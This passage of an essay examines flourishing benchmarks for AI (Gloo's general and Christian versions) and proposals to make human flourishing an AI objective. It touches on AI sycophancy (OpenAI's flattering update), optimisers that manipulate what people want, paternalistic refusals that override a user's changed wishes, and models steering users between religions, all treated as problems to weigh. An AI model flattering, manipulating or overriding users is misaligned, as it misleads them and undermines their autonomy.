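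In July 2025, o3 had the highest overall score of 28 models, 72 out of 100. No model reached 90 in every dimension, which is the threshold Hilliard and colleagues set for strong alignment, though they admit it is "somewhat arbitrary". Using the geometric mean made little difference to o3, whose ordinary average would have been about 73. The choice of dimensions affected its overall score more, since it would have been 78 without the faith dimension.

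VanderWeele chose his main domains because nearly everyone wants them and because each is an end in itself, which is close to Aristotle's test. By that standard, two of the benchmark's seven dimensions don't belong. VanderWeele values financial security as a means of sustaining the other goods, and he considers religious community a pathway to flourishing, not a principal part of it. Gloo added faith partly because the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, had found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. That finding is evidence for faith's instrumental value, but it can't show that communion with God is also good in itself, as many believers would say it is.

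It is also unclear how closely the benchmark relates to flourishing. About 22 per cent of the original questions tested anatomy, medicine and nutrition, and about as many were multiple-choice moral scenarios. Hilliard and colleagues explain that the mix mainly reflected which questions were already available. A model can answer all of them very well without improving anyone's life. Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time instead, to find out whether an AI system helps them grow or makes them dependent.

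Gloo has since changed the test, and the scores have risen.

| Round | Models | Questions | Best general score | Best Christian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 28 | 1,229 | 72 | Not tested |
| December 2025 | 20 | 807 | 85 | 70 |
| June 2026 | 36 | 807 | 84 | 78 |

The same o3 model scored 72 in July 2025 and 84 in December, so much of the rise probably comes from the new questions. In the latest round, four OpenAI models led the general version with scores of 83 or 84 (Gloo, 2026). Five models took the test in both December and June. Three of them had the same general score both times, and the other two fell by four points (*FAI Insights Report*, Gloo, 2026). One of these two, GPT-5.1, fell from 83 to 37 per cent on the factual questions about character, although Gloo had not changed the test.

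### The same answers by a Christian standard

The Christian scores come from *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, April 2026), which kept the questions and the arithmetic but gave the judges Christian expertise and a Christian rubric. All 20 models scored lower, and their average fell from 78 to 61. Faith scores dropped by 31 points and health scores by only 5.

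Skytland and colleagues give the example of a person struggling to forgive a friend. Advice to keep a journal, talk to a therapist and let go of resentment for one's own sake does well on the general version. It does badly on the Christian version because it treats forgiveness as a way of coping and doesn't mention God's grace or reconciliation. They conclude that the models are not neutral and default to "procedural secularism", which puts individual autonomy first, uses the language of therapy and avoids religious commitments.

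They are right that advice about how to live can't be wholly neutral, but the fall in scores is weak evidence of a specifically secular bias. There is good reason for a chatbot that hasn't been told a user's religion not to answer from within one, and an answer written for everyone would probably lose points under a strict Buddhist or Marxist rubric too. The result is better evidence that the benchmark depends on the conception of flourishing behind the judges' standards, since changing that conception can lower a model's score by 17 points.

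By June 2026 the best Christian score had risen to 78, and Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* reports an average of 50 for faith. Gloo warns that much of the improvement may come from testing different models, and that the judges may also have changed. GPT-5.2, one of the two top-scoring models, had scored 66 in December, though Gloo doesn't list it among the five models it tested both times.

### Flourishing as an objective

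In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI safety research resembles psychology before it took an interest in well-being. Psychologists had learned a great deal about treating illness but not about what makes a life good, and AI researchers have similarly concentrated on preventing harm. *Positive Alignment* proposes that developers continue that work and also build systems that actively support flourishing, for example by choosing training data that shows people living well and giving systems a memory of users' long-term goals.

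They decline to choose between pleasure, desire satisfaction, a list of goods and the exercise of human capacities. They expect these to support one another: virtues help people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. That is often true, but in the hard cases the goods conflict. Ruth's devotion to her clinic and her brother leaves her worn out. A system that advised her would have to give more weight to either her exhaustion or her commitments, and a theory that includes all these goods doesn't determine which.

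Ruan and colleagues come closer to a specification. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and define the flourishing of a society as a weighted sum *F* whose six weights add up to 1. They propose that an AI system should maximise

*R* = *α*Π + *β F*,

where Π is profit, output or whatever else its owner wants. As AI makes goods abundant, *β* is supposed to approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. But *β* doesn't determine this alone. If *α* is also 1 and profit varies much more than flourishing, the system will still mostly pursue profit.

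They also define the return on flourishing as the change in *F* divided by the resources used. This ratio is useful for comparing ways to spend a fixed budget, but it would be a poor goal. Maximising it would favour a kind message that adds 1 unit of flourishing using 1 unit of resources (a return of 1) over a hospital that adds 50 units using 100 (a return of 0.5).

Ruan and colleagues don't want anyone to use their formula as a ready-made reward. They require several safeguards before a company expands its use of an AI system. No important dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, no affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold up under different weights. In their invented example, a company raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. This would count as a success in a conventional assessment,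 but under their rules the company has to redesign the work.

These safeguards would also rule out the worst actions in the imaginary town, since they would forbid killing 900 people whatever the effect on the average. But the minimums also rely on measurements, and Ruan and colleagues note that a figure such as use of support services can rise either because people are doing worse or because help has become easier to get. And nothing would lead a powerful optimiser to protect a good that nobody had thought to include, just as nothing led the smile-maximiser to protect anything but smiles.

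### Weights, paternalism and whose conception counts

The formula may favour a shorter working week or more overtime, depending on whether relationships or money are given more weight. Ruan and colleagues answer that the people affected should help set the weights and minimums, not just the company using the system. This gives the weights some legitimacy, though a vote can't show that they are correct. A group might also agree on an average weight that suits none of its members.

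A system that aims at people's flourishing might also override what they want. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals someone else imposes on her. They think users should be able to choose between a system that holds them to their long-term aims and one that simply follows instructions. This works well for someone who asks a chatbot to help her stop gambling, but it is harder to apply if she later changes her mind and asks for betting odds. Her earlier consent gives the system a reason to refuse, but in other cases a person may have good reasons for changing her mind. Many people will also never choose, so developers still have to decide the system's default behavior.

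The Christian benchmark shows how much depends on whose idea of flourishing developers use, and including more traditions doesn't solve the problem. CEFE-AI's *Multi-University Consortium Launches First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports that most of 1,125 Americans surveyed expected answers to ethical questions to include religious perspectives, and that nearly all the models tested left them out. But when its researchers asked 20 models about religious conversion, the models steered people towards some faiths and away from others. So developers who add religious perspectives must also decide which religions to include and how to treat them.

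Laukkonen and colleagues respond that many communities and institutions should share the decision, so that no single company or government makes it for everyone. As a step toward this, they cite a project in which about a thousand people helped draft principles that Anthropic used to train a model. The model showed less social bias than before and performed just as well on standard tests. But communities contain dissenters, and a religious group's chatbot might serve the group's leaders better than it serves a teenager who wants to leave. Laukkonen and colleagues would protect liberty and pluralism, and they admit that this is also a choice of values.

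### Following people's preferences instead

Perhaps AI systems should do what people want, without any theory of the good. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting, and to let people switch it off if they object. In the town, it would probably open the clinics, since hardly anyone wants a paralysed face. It would also leave most people outside the experience machine, whereas a pleasure-maximiser might put them in.

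But OpenAI's sycophantic update also gave many users something they liked. If someone has learned to expect very little, a machine that satisfied her wishes would leave her deprived. It might also be easier for a powerful machine to change what people want than to provide it. And when people's preferences conflict, the machine has to weigh one person's against another's, which is as hard as comparing Ines's pleasure with Tomas's.

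In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested a remedy called coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This deals with flattery and low expectations, but it brings back the worry about paternalism, because the machine would act on wishes that nobody actually has. Laukkonen and colleagues also doubt that people's ideas of flourishing would converge on one coherent answer.

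Preferences may work better as a limit on what an AI system does than as its goal. The townspeople could be wrong about what would make them happiest and still be entitled to refuse the electrodes. Some hedonists could accept such a limit only as a useful precaution, since they think refusing bliss can only make a life worse. But a hedonist who is unsure of her theory, or of how well anyone has specified it, has a strong reason to want that precaution.
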